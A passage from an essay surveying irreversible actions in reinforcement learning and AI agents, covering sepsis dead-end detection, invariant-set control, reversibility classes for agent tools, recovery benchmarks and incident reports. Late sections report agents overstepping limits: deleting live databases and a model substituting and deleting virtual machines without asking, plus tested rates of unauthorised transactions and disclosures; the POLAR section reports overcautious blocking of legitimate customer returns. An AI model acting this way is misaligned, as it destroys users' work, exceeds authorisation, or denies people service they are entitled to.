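However, the cap is weak protection where a single failure is unacceptable. If an action has an even chance of leading to a dead-end, the agent may still choose it up to half the time, so that action can send the agent into a dead-end on a quarter of its visits to the state. The rule makes sense for exploration in a simulator, where the aim is to waste fewer episodes. Surgery or flying would need a much stricter rule. The rule is also useful only before the agent enters a dead-end, because all the caps there are zero and no policy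 can satisfy them.

### Dead-ends in intensive care

Fatemi and colleagues applied this theory to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors can't try random treatments on patients, so the study used records of 19,611 intensive-care patients, of whom 1,881 died. The researchers averaged the 44 measurements in the records over four-hour periods. There were 25 possible treatments, each combining one of five dose levels of intravenous fluid with one of five dose levels of drugs that raise blood pressure.

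One neural network summarised each patient's history as a state. A second estimated the lowest attainable probability of death, and a third estimated the highest attainable probability of recovery. The third would be redundant if the estimates were perfect, but with limited data it serves as a check. The researchers trained the networks on three quarters of the patients and tested them on a fifth, which included 282 who had died and 2,660 who had survived.

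A patient's state received a red flag if, for the median treatment, the estimated lowest risk of death was above 25% and the estimated best chance of recovery was below 75%. The main results were:

- At 24 hours before death, the system flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to patients who died, with a false positive rate of 0.6%.
- At 48 hours before death, it identified 2.7% of the patients who died as already in a dead-end, with a false positive rate of 0.2%.
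- Among patients who died, 32.6% kept a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors.

The low false positive rates are misleading because many more patients survived than died. If the 24-hour rates applied to all the test patients, the system would flag about 34 who died and 16 who survived, so roughly one flag in three would be a false alarm. Such flags could still usefully prompt a doctor to look again, but they would be a very poor basis for giving up on a patient, and Fatemi and colleagues say nobody should use the system to withhold care.

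The researchers conclude that dead-ends exist in the data and that some treatments may have led patients into them. In 151 patients with long enough records, the estimated values began to worsen 4 to 8 hours before the first flag, when treatments that the system rated as safer were available. Until then, survivors and non-survivors had similar values and similar scores on a standard scale of organ failure, which the researchers take as evidence that the groups did not differ at the outset.

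I find the evidence for a warning signal fairly convincing and the evidence for dead-ends much weaker. A real dead-end has a 100% risk of death, but a red flag requires an estimated risk of only 25%. The records also can't show what would have happened under another treatment. Doctors give high doses to patients who worry them, sometimes for reasons that aren't recorded, so a network can learn to associate high doses with death even where they help. Fatemi and colleagues leave this confounding to later work, along with tests at another hospital and a review by clinicians.

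The study's main attraction for the wider problem of traps is that its system learns from patients who died, so it never has to make a fatal mistake itself. This works only for dangers that have already harmed many others in similar circumstances and that somebody recorded in detail.

### Safety by construction

Control engineers have long guaranteed that a machine stays out of danger by finding an *invariant* set, which is a set of safe states that a suitable controller can keep the machine in forever. If the agent takes only actions that keep it in the set, it can explore freely, even at random.

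*Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026) does this by changing what counts as an action. Its agent flies a simulated quadcopter to a point and makes it hover there. The agent chooses from a table of settings for a conventional flight controller, each of which the researchers have shown to be stable, and never controls the rotors directly. They ran 40 simulated flights with the trained policy and 40 with each of three more random ones. No flight became unsafe, even when the policy picked settings at random. That random policy flew less efficiently, though, and changed settings an average of 987 times per ten-second flight, compared with 27 for the trained policy.

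I think the proof covers less than the paper claims. It shows that the quadcopter stays within a safe set under each setting, but that set depends on the setting. A state that is safe under one setting may lie outside the safe set of another, and switching between stable controllers can produce unstable behaviour. The simulations suggest that this isn't a problem here, but a guarantee for every sequence of settings would need a single safe set that works for all of them.

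Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, address a different obstacle, which is that invariant sets are hard to calculate for complicated machines. Their method starts with a small set that engineers can verify, such as states close to steady hovering, and extends it with a learned backup policy:

1. The backup policy learns to bring the machine back to the small set quickly and safely. In training it earns $\beta^N$ for arriving safely after $N$ steps, with $\beta$ below 1, and nothing if it breaks a safety limit on the way.
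2. While the machine runs, a computer repeatedly simulates what would happen if the backup policy took over. The machine is in the extended safe set if the backup would get it back within a fixed time without breaking a limit.
3. A second policy learns the actual task. Whenever it proposes an action, a final layer replaces it with the closest action that keeps a safe backup available.

This is the same idea as Eysenbach and colleagues' reset policy, except that their agent relies on a learned estimate of whether it can get back, which may be wrong in unfamiliar states. Here the computer uses a model of the machine to calculate the whole return journey. The guarantee holds even if the backup policy is poor, but a poor policy makes the safe set smaller and restricts the agent more.

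In the harder of two simulated tasks, a quadcopter had to follow a vertical loop that rose to 3.5 metres, although the ceiling was at 3 metres. Yun and colleagues trained each method ten times and ran 1,000 test flights after each training run.

| Method | Flights that stayed below the ceiling | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learning, low penalty for crossing the ceiling | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
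| Standard learning, high penalty | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Safety layer with a hand-designed backup | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Safety layer with a learned backup | 100% | 0.59 m |

A high penalty nearly eliminates violations in this task, but a safety guarantee should rule out the ones that remain. The quadcopter also flew much more accurately with the learned backup than with the hand-designed one, because the learned backup could recover from more positions near the ceiling. When the researchers removed the safety layer after training, none of the flights stayed safe, because the policy had learned to rely on it. Removing the layer to save computing time would therefore be a serious mistake.

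The guarantee requires a model, either equations or a suitable simulator, that predicts exactly how the machine will respond to each command. Yun and colleagues consider this requirement reasonable because formal guarantees are generally impossible without prior knowledge of the dynamics. In Kosoy's mirror-image environments, for example, an agent that doesn't know which action leads to the trap has nothing to simulate. Yun and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a real quadcopter or extended it to uncertain dynamics and to limits that a machine has to detect with its own sensors.

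Such models exist for many machines with well-understood physics, and for those machines I would choose this approach over a learned estimate of reversibility. It is much less useful for an agent whose mistakes depend on how other people react, because nobody can yet model people accurately enough to simulate recovery.

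## Which actions of today's AI agents cannot be undone?

Many AI agents in use in 2026 are language models connected to tools. The model reads a request and writes commands, and a program carries them out, for example by editing a file, changing a database or sending an email.

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, write that developers usually build and test agents in episodes. The agent receives a task, finishes it and resets. In a test environment, the reset can cover everything the agent touched. On a live system only the agent starts afresh, while the files it deleted stay deleted. (In computer security, "agent traps" means malicious content that somebody plants for an agent to read, which is a different problem.)

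### Classes of reversibility

Several papers from 2026 sort an agent's actions by how far anybody can undo them. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use four classes:

- **Idempotent** actions, such as reading a file, don't change the outside world.
- **Reversible** actions have an exact inverse. An agent that creates a file can delete it again.
- **Compensable** actions have no exact inverse, but a further action leads to an acceptable state. After a mistaken email, the agent can send a correction.
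- **Irreversible** actions have no compensation, or only one that costs too much. Deleting the only copy of some data is an example.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses a five-step scale from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). Its extra class, R3, mainly covers changes that only a person or an outside process can repair. Waghmare and Sufi suggest that an agent should act freely at R0, notify the user after acting at R1, ask first or stay within an agreed budget at R2, ask first at R3, and never take an R4 action on its own initiative. The table applies both schemes to six actions.

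| Action | Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | idempotent | R0 |
| Deleting a file that has a backup | reversible | R1 if the agent can restore it, R3 if a person has to |
| Booking a ticket with a cancellation fee | compensable | R2 |
| Emailing a customer | compensable | R4 |
| Deleting the only copy of some data | irreversible | R4 |
| Disclosing a medical record | irreversible | R4 |

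The schemes classify email differently because the first is based on whether the user could accept the final result, and the second on whether an outsider has received something. A correction can fix an email with the wrong meeting time, but not one with everybody's salaries attached. A single label for the "send email" tool therefore has to be based on the worse case.

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. A full record of that state must exist, the agent must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A backup alone meets only the first condition. Disclosure always fails the third, because deleting a message doesn't remove it from the reader's memory.

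They applied their scale to 536 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. Of these, 333 change nothing. They labelled 115 of the other 203 irreversible and only 31 exactly restorable. These numbers count the tools available, not how often agents use them, and the labels are drafts written with AI assistance. When one author reviewed 148 of the labels, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, only 75 stayed the same and 67 moved towards irreversible. This suggests that even people who study reversibility find it hard to judge from a tool's description.

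### Rolling back the agent but not the world

Zhai and colleagues divide an agent's state into its *context* and the outside world. The context is the text that the model works from, including instructions, earlier reasoning and the results of its commands. An engineer can always return the context to an earlier point by deleting everything after it, but only some changes to the outside world can be undone.

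Rolling back only an agent's context can lead it to repeat an action that cannot be undone. Suppose an agent emails 200 customers the wrong delivery date, and an engineer then restores the context from before the email. The customers still have the wrong date, and the agent no longer has a record of the email, so it may send it again. Waghmare and Sufi cite a system, ACRFence, that restricts such repeats by keeping a separate record of irreversible effects.

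Agents with long-term memory are harder to roll back. Ding and colleagues point out that a deleted record can survive in a summary the agent made from it. They classified 435 works on such agents and found that researchers focus more on storing and retrieving information than on repairing or removing it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an attempt to find out how a new model would have behaved in old coding sessions. Replaying these sessions is difficult because the original commands changed systems outside the model's context. OpenAI therefore had another model simulate those systems' responses, using a copy of the code as it was at the time. When a model compared real and simulated sessions and had to identify the real one, it picked the simulated one 42% of the time. With a perfect simulation, it would do so 50% of the time.

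Zhai and colleagues also study what happens when a user changes a request halfway through. Their algorithm finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request and rolls back to just before it. In tests with simulated tools, this worked about as well as restarting from scratch, and the agent discarded 14.6 times fewer steps. However, once the agent has taken a conflicting action, no algorithm can avoid having to compensate for it, and if the action was irreversible, the agent can't fully satisfy the new request. These limits follow directly from the definitions, so the practical advice is to change the tools or postpone the irreversible steps.

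Zhai and colleagues also state that $n$ steps contain, on average, at least $(1-\rho)n$ actions with unavoidable costs, where $\rho$ is the share of available tools that are idempotent or reversible. That would follow if the agent used all its tools equally often, but it may not. An agent that has a payment tool and never calls it incurs no such cost from that tool. If email is the only one of an agent's ten tools that is neither idempotent nor reversible, $\rho$ is 0.9, but an agent that sends an email at every step still takes $n$ such actions.

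### What compensation leaves behind

Compensation means offsetting an action with another action prepared in advance. The idea comes from database research of the 1980s, which divided long transactions into smaller steps and gave each step a compensating action. Cancelling a ticket frees the seat, but the fee is lost. A refund returns the money, but the customer may have been unable to pay the rent while waiting for it. Compensation therefore limits a loss, and how much remains depends on what people did before the compensating action.

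Even an exact undo can cause damage if someone else has been working on the same system. Waghmare and Sufi tested this in eight cases where an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited it too. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit removed that edit but also erased the colleague's work in all eight cases. A method that merged the versions kept the colleague's work every time. It removed the agent's edit in the four cases where the two had changed separate paragraphs, and left the four where they had changed the same line for a person to resolve.

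They found similar problems in other software. In Git, which programmers use to record versions of their code, a common undo command steps back by one version. If a colleague has saved a version since the agent did, the command removes the colleague's version from the branch and leaves the agent's. In a database, deleting a table that the agent created also deletes any rows a colleague has since added. The database then looks exactly as it did before the agent acted, so a test that only compared it with the starting state would report a perfect recovery.

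On a shared system, people may no longer want to restore the state from before an agent acted, because doing so would also erase any work others have done since. Resets in reinforcement learning rarely have this problem, because nobody else works inside the simulator.

The same action can also be reversible in one program but not in another. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved drafts. Reopening the tab restored a draft in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. None of the three browsers restored a draft in an editor with formatting.

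### When an agent doesn't know whether its action worked

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, tested how well agents recover when something goes wrong partway through a task. The benchmark has 36 workflows and 36 fault scenarios in eight business domains, including payments, databases and customer messaging. Each trial consists of two runs with the same random seed, one normal and one with a fault. This makes it possible to separate agents that can't recover from agents that couldn't do the task anyway. If $C_i$ is 1 when the agent succeeds in the normal run of trial $i$, and $F_i$ is 1 when it succeeds despite the fault, the recovery rate is

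$$\frac{\sum_i C_i F_i}{\sum_i C_i}.$$

An agent that normally completes 80 of 100 tasks, and completes 40 of those 80 despite a fault, has a recovery rate of 50%.

The main study used 12 of the workflows and one kind of fault, a lost confirmation. For example, an agent renews a subscription and the payment service charges the customer, but the connection drops before the agent receives the confirmation. If the agent tries again without checking, the customer pays twice.

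Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of normal runs but recovered in only 46.7% of the trials where they had shown they could do the task. When the agents just retried after an error, 53% of trials ended with a duplicate effect, such as a second charge. Two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, completed 79% of normal runs and, with simple retries, recovered in about 21% of the trials where they were capable of the task.

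The timing of the fault made a large difference. The table shows recovery rates for the two commercial models on four workflows where the researchers could test all three timings.

| Method | Before the change | Partway through | After the change, before confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with an idempotency key | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Retry with a local log of actions | 77% | 0% | 46% |
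| Check first, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

An *idempotency key* is a label that lets a server recognise a repeated request and ignore it. It works only if the server supports it, and only three of the 12 services in the main study did. When Sah and colleagues added this support to all 12, the commercial models' recovery rate rose from 33% to 97%, with no duplicates. In most of the 21 remaining failures, the model had returned an empty or invalid response before using any tool.

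Faults partway through a change were much harder to handle. Checking first solved the cloud workflow completely but none of the other three. In the Git workflow, a leftover lock file blocked every further attempt. In the storage workflow, the check didn't show the half-finished upload. In the database workflow, the agent was left with a partly created table. Even if an agent knows what went wrong, it can't recover without a permitted way to repair the fault.

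UndoBench gives strong evidence that recovery depends on how the surrounding services work, since changing only the servers nearly solved the lost-confirmation problem. But the published experiments hardly test undoing. Sah and colleagues left out methods that restore a checkpoint or carry out prepared compensating actions, because these didn't fit all the workflows. The experiments also cover only faults that the researchers introduced, not an agent's own bad decisions. And the company can usually refund a duplicate charge.

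### Refusing actions that have no way back

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe a program that looks for a way back before the agent acts. For each tool that changes something, a person writes down in advance how to reverse it and how confident they are, as a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. Each reversing step then gets a score:

| Way back | Score |
|---|---|
| An exact inverse | $w$ |
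| An inverse that works only under some condition | $w$ if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Compensation with a loss | $w(1-\text{loss})$ |
| None, because the action uses something up | 0 |
| None, because the action has an outside effect | 0 |

A sequence of actions gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the sequence if that score is below 0.80. With a weight of 0.95, compensation that loses 10% scores 0.855 and passes, but compensation that loses 20% scores 0.76 and is blocked.

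Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The average task score improved in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. For the airline, four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two strongest scored lower. For the shop, five of the six scored lower. The score of gpt-oss-120B, the largest open model tested, fell from 0.455 to 0.213 in the shop, where POLAR blocked its attempts to return delivered goods 150 times. Customers are often entitled to return goods, so a rule that blocks irreversible actions can easily prevent an agent from doing its task.

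The gains may also have little to do with reversibility. In one variant for the airline, POLAR recognised only exact inverses. No airline tool had one, so it blocked almost every change, yet the score improved by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full method in the same experiments. Blocking changes may help because weaker agents make many they shouldn't. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the task score doesn't measure prevented harm. They didn't check which of the 1,745 blocked decisions would have been harmful, or carry out the proposed reversals to see whether they work.

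### How permanent were the losses?

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental companies. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Jeremy Crane, said the same command also erased the backups stored with the database, and the outage lasted 30 hours. The cloud provider, Railway, later restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, although at first it seemed unable to recover any of it.

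The PocketOS deletion therefore belongs in R3, although for several days it looked like R4. Neither the agent nor its user could have repaired it. The deletion also shows that a backup gives little protection if the agent's command can delete it.

A second case had a worse outcome. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data, so some of the loss appears permanent.

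In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI describes a similar case from its own offices. A user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. When the model couldn't find them where it looked, it substituted machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone.

Reports of such incidents sometimes get the cause wrong. In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 lost the edited season of a reality show, and *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (Euronews, 2026) covered the disputed claim that an AI agent was responsible. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 denied the claim. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) reports that the broadcaster blamed human error and a failed backup. The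 show needed a complete re-edit, which moved its premiere to 2027. Re-editing is compensation in the strict sense, because it gives TV4 a finished season but does not recover the lost months of work.

These cases show that agents can cause permanent losses, but not how often they do, because the news seldom covers deleted data that someone restored from a backup.

### Destructive actions in OpenAI's tests

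Some measurements appear in system cards, the safety reports that AI companies publish with new models. To test GPT-5.6, OpenAI planted a user's changes in the way of a coding task and checked whether the model overwrote them. The strongest version, Sol, scored 0.83 for not overwriting them, compared with 0.88 for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Both scored 0.44 on a stricter measure that also required completing the task correctly.

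OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers a wider range of harm. OpenAI placed its models in realistic office software, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files that made mistakes easy. Every task could be completed safely. OpenAI tested each model with and without a *confirmation policy*, which is instructions on when to ask the user before acting.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | Sol with the policy | GPT-6 Astra | Astra with the policy |
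|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data disclosure | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

Destructive actions disappeared from the results, but disclosures remained. Disclosures are the worse problem for reversibility because nothing can repair them, whereas a good backup can repair a deletion. The confirmation policy also made no real difference to how often Astra disclosed data. This may be because a model asks for permission only when it recognises an action as risky, and sharing a document may look like ordinary office work.

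These rates come from tasks that OpenAI made difficult on purpose, so they are weak evidence of the rates in ordinary use. A rate of 0.0% also doesn't rule out rare failures, which matter when the loss is permanent.

### Losses to users, not traps for the agent

None of these agents fell into a trap of its own. Deleting the PocketOS database did not affect the model, which could start its next task as capable as before. The company bore the loss, which, like an injury to a pedestrian, counts as a trap for the agent only if the agent's reward reflects it.

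The theorem about asymptotically optimal agents doesn't apply directly either. Those agents must keep trying everything in case an action leads to heaven, but developers don't design language-model agents to be asymptotically optimal. OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour in coding to agents being too eager to finish the task and assuming that anything the user hasn't clearly forbidden is allowed. GPT-5.6 Sol deleted machines 5, 6 and 7 because it was trying to complete a job, not to find out what would happen.

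This also limits how much methods based on unfamiliarity could help. Plaut's agents ask for help when a situation is unlike anything they know, but deleting a virtual machine is a routine command, and only the choice of machine was wrong. A rule requiring confirmation for every deletion would have caught the mistake without measuring unfamiliarity, but it would also have led to many unnecessary questions.

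Repeated risks also add up for today's AI agents. If one task in 100,000 ended in a permanent loss, a million tasks would produce ten such losses on average.

Agents that keep a memory between tasks come closest to a trap in the formal sense. Ding and colleagues warn that an old record can override fresh evidence because nothing marks it as out of date. Suppose an agent once noted that a database was unsafe. If it always obeys the note, it never finds out that somebody has fixed the database, much as AIXI with a dogmatic prior never tests its belief that other actions lead to hell. Unlike AIXI, the agent has an owner who can end this by deleting the note and any summaries the agent made from it.
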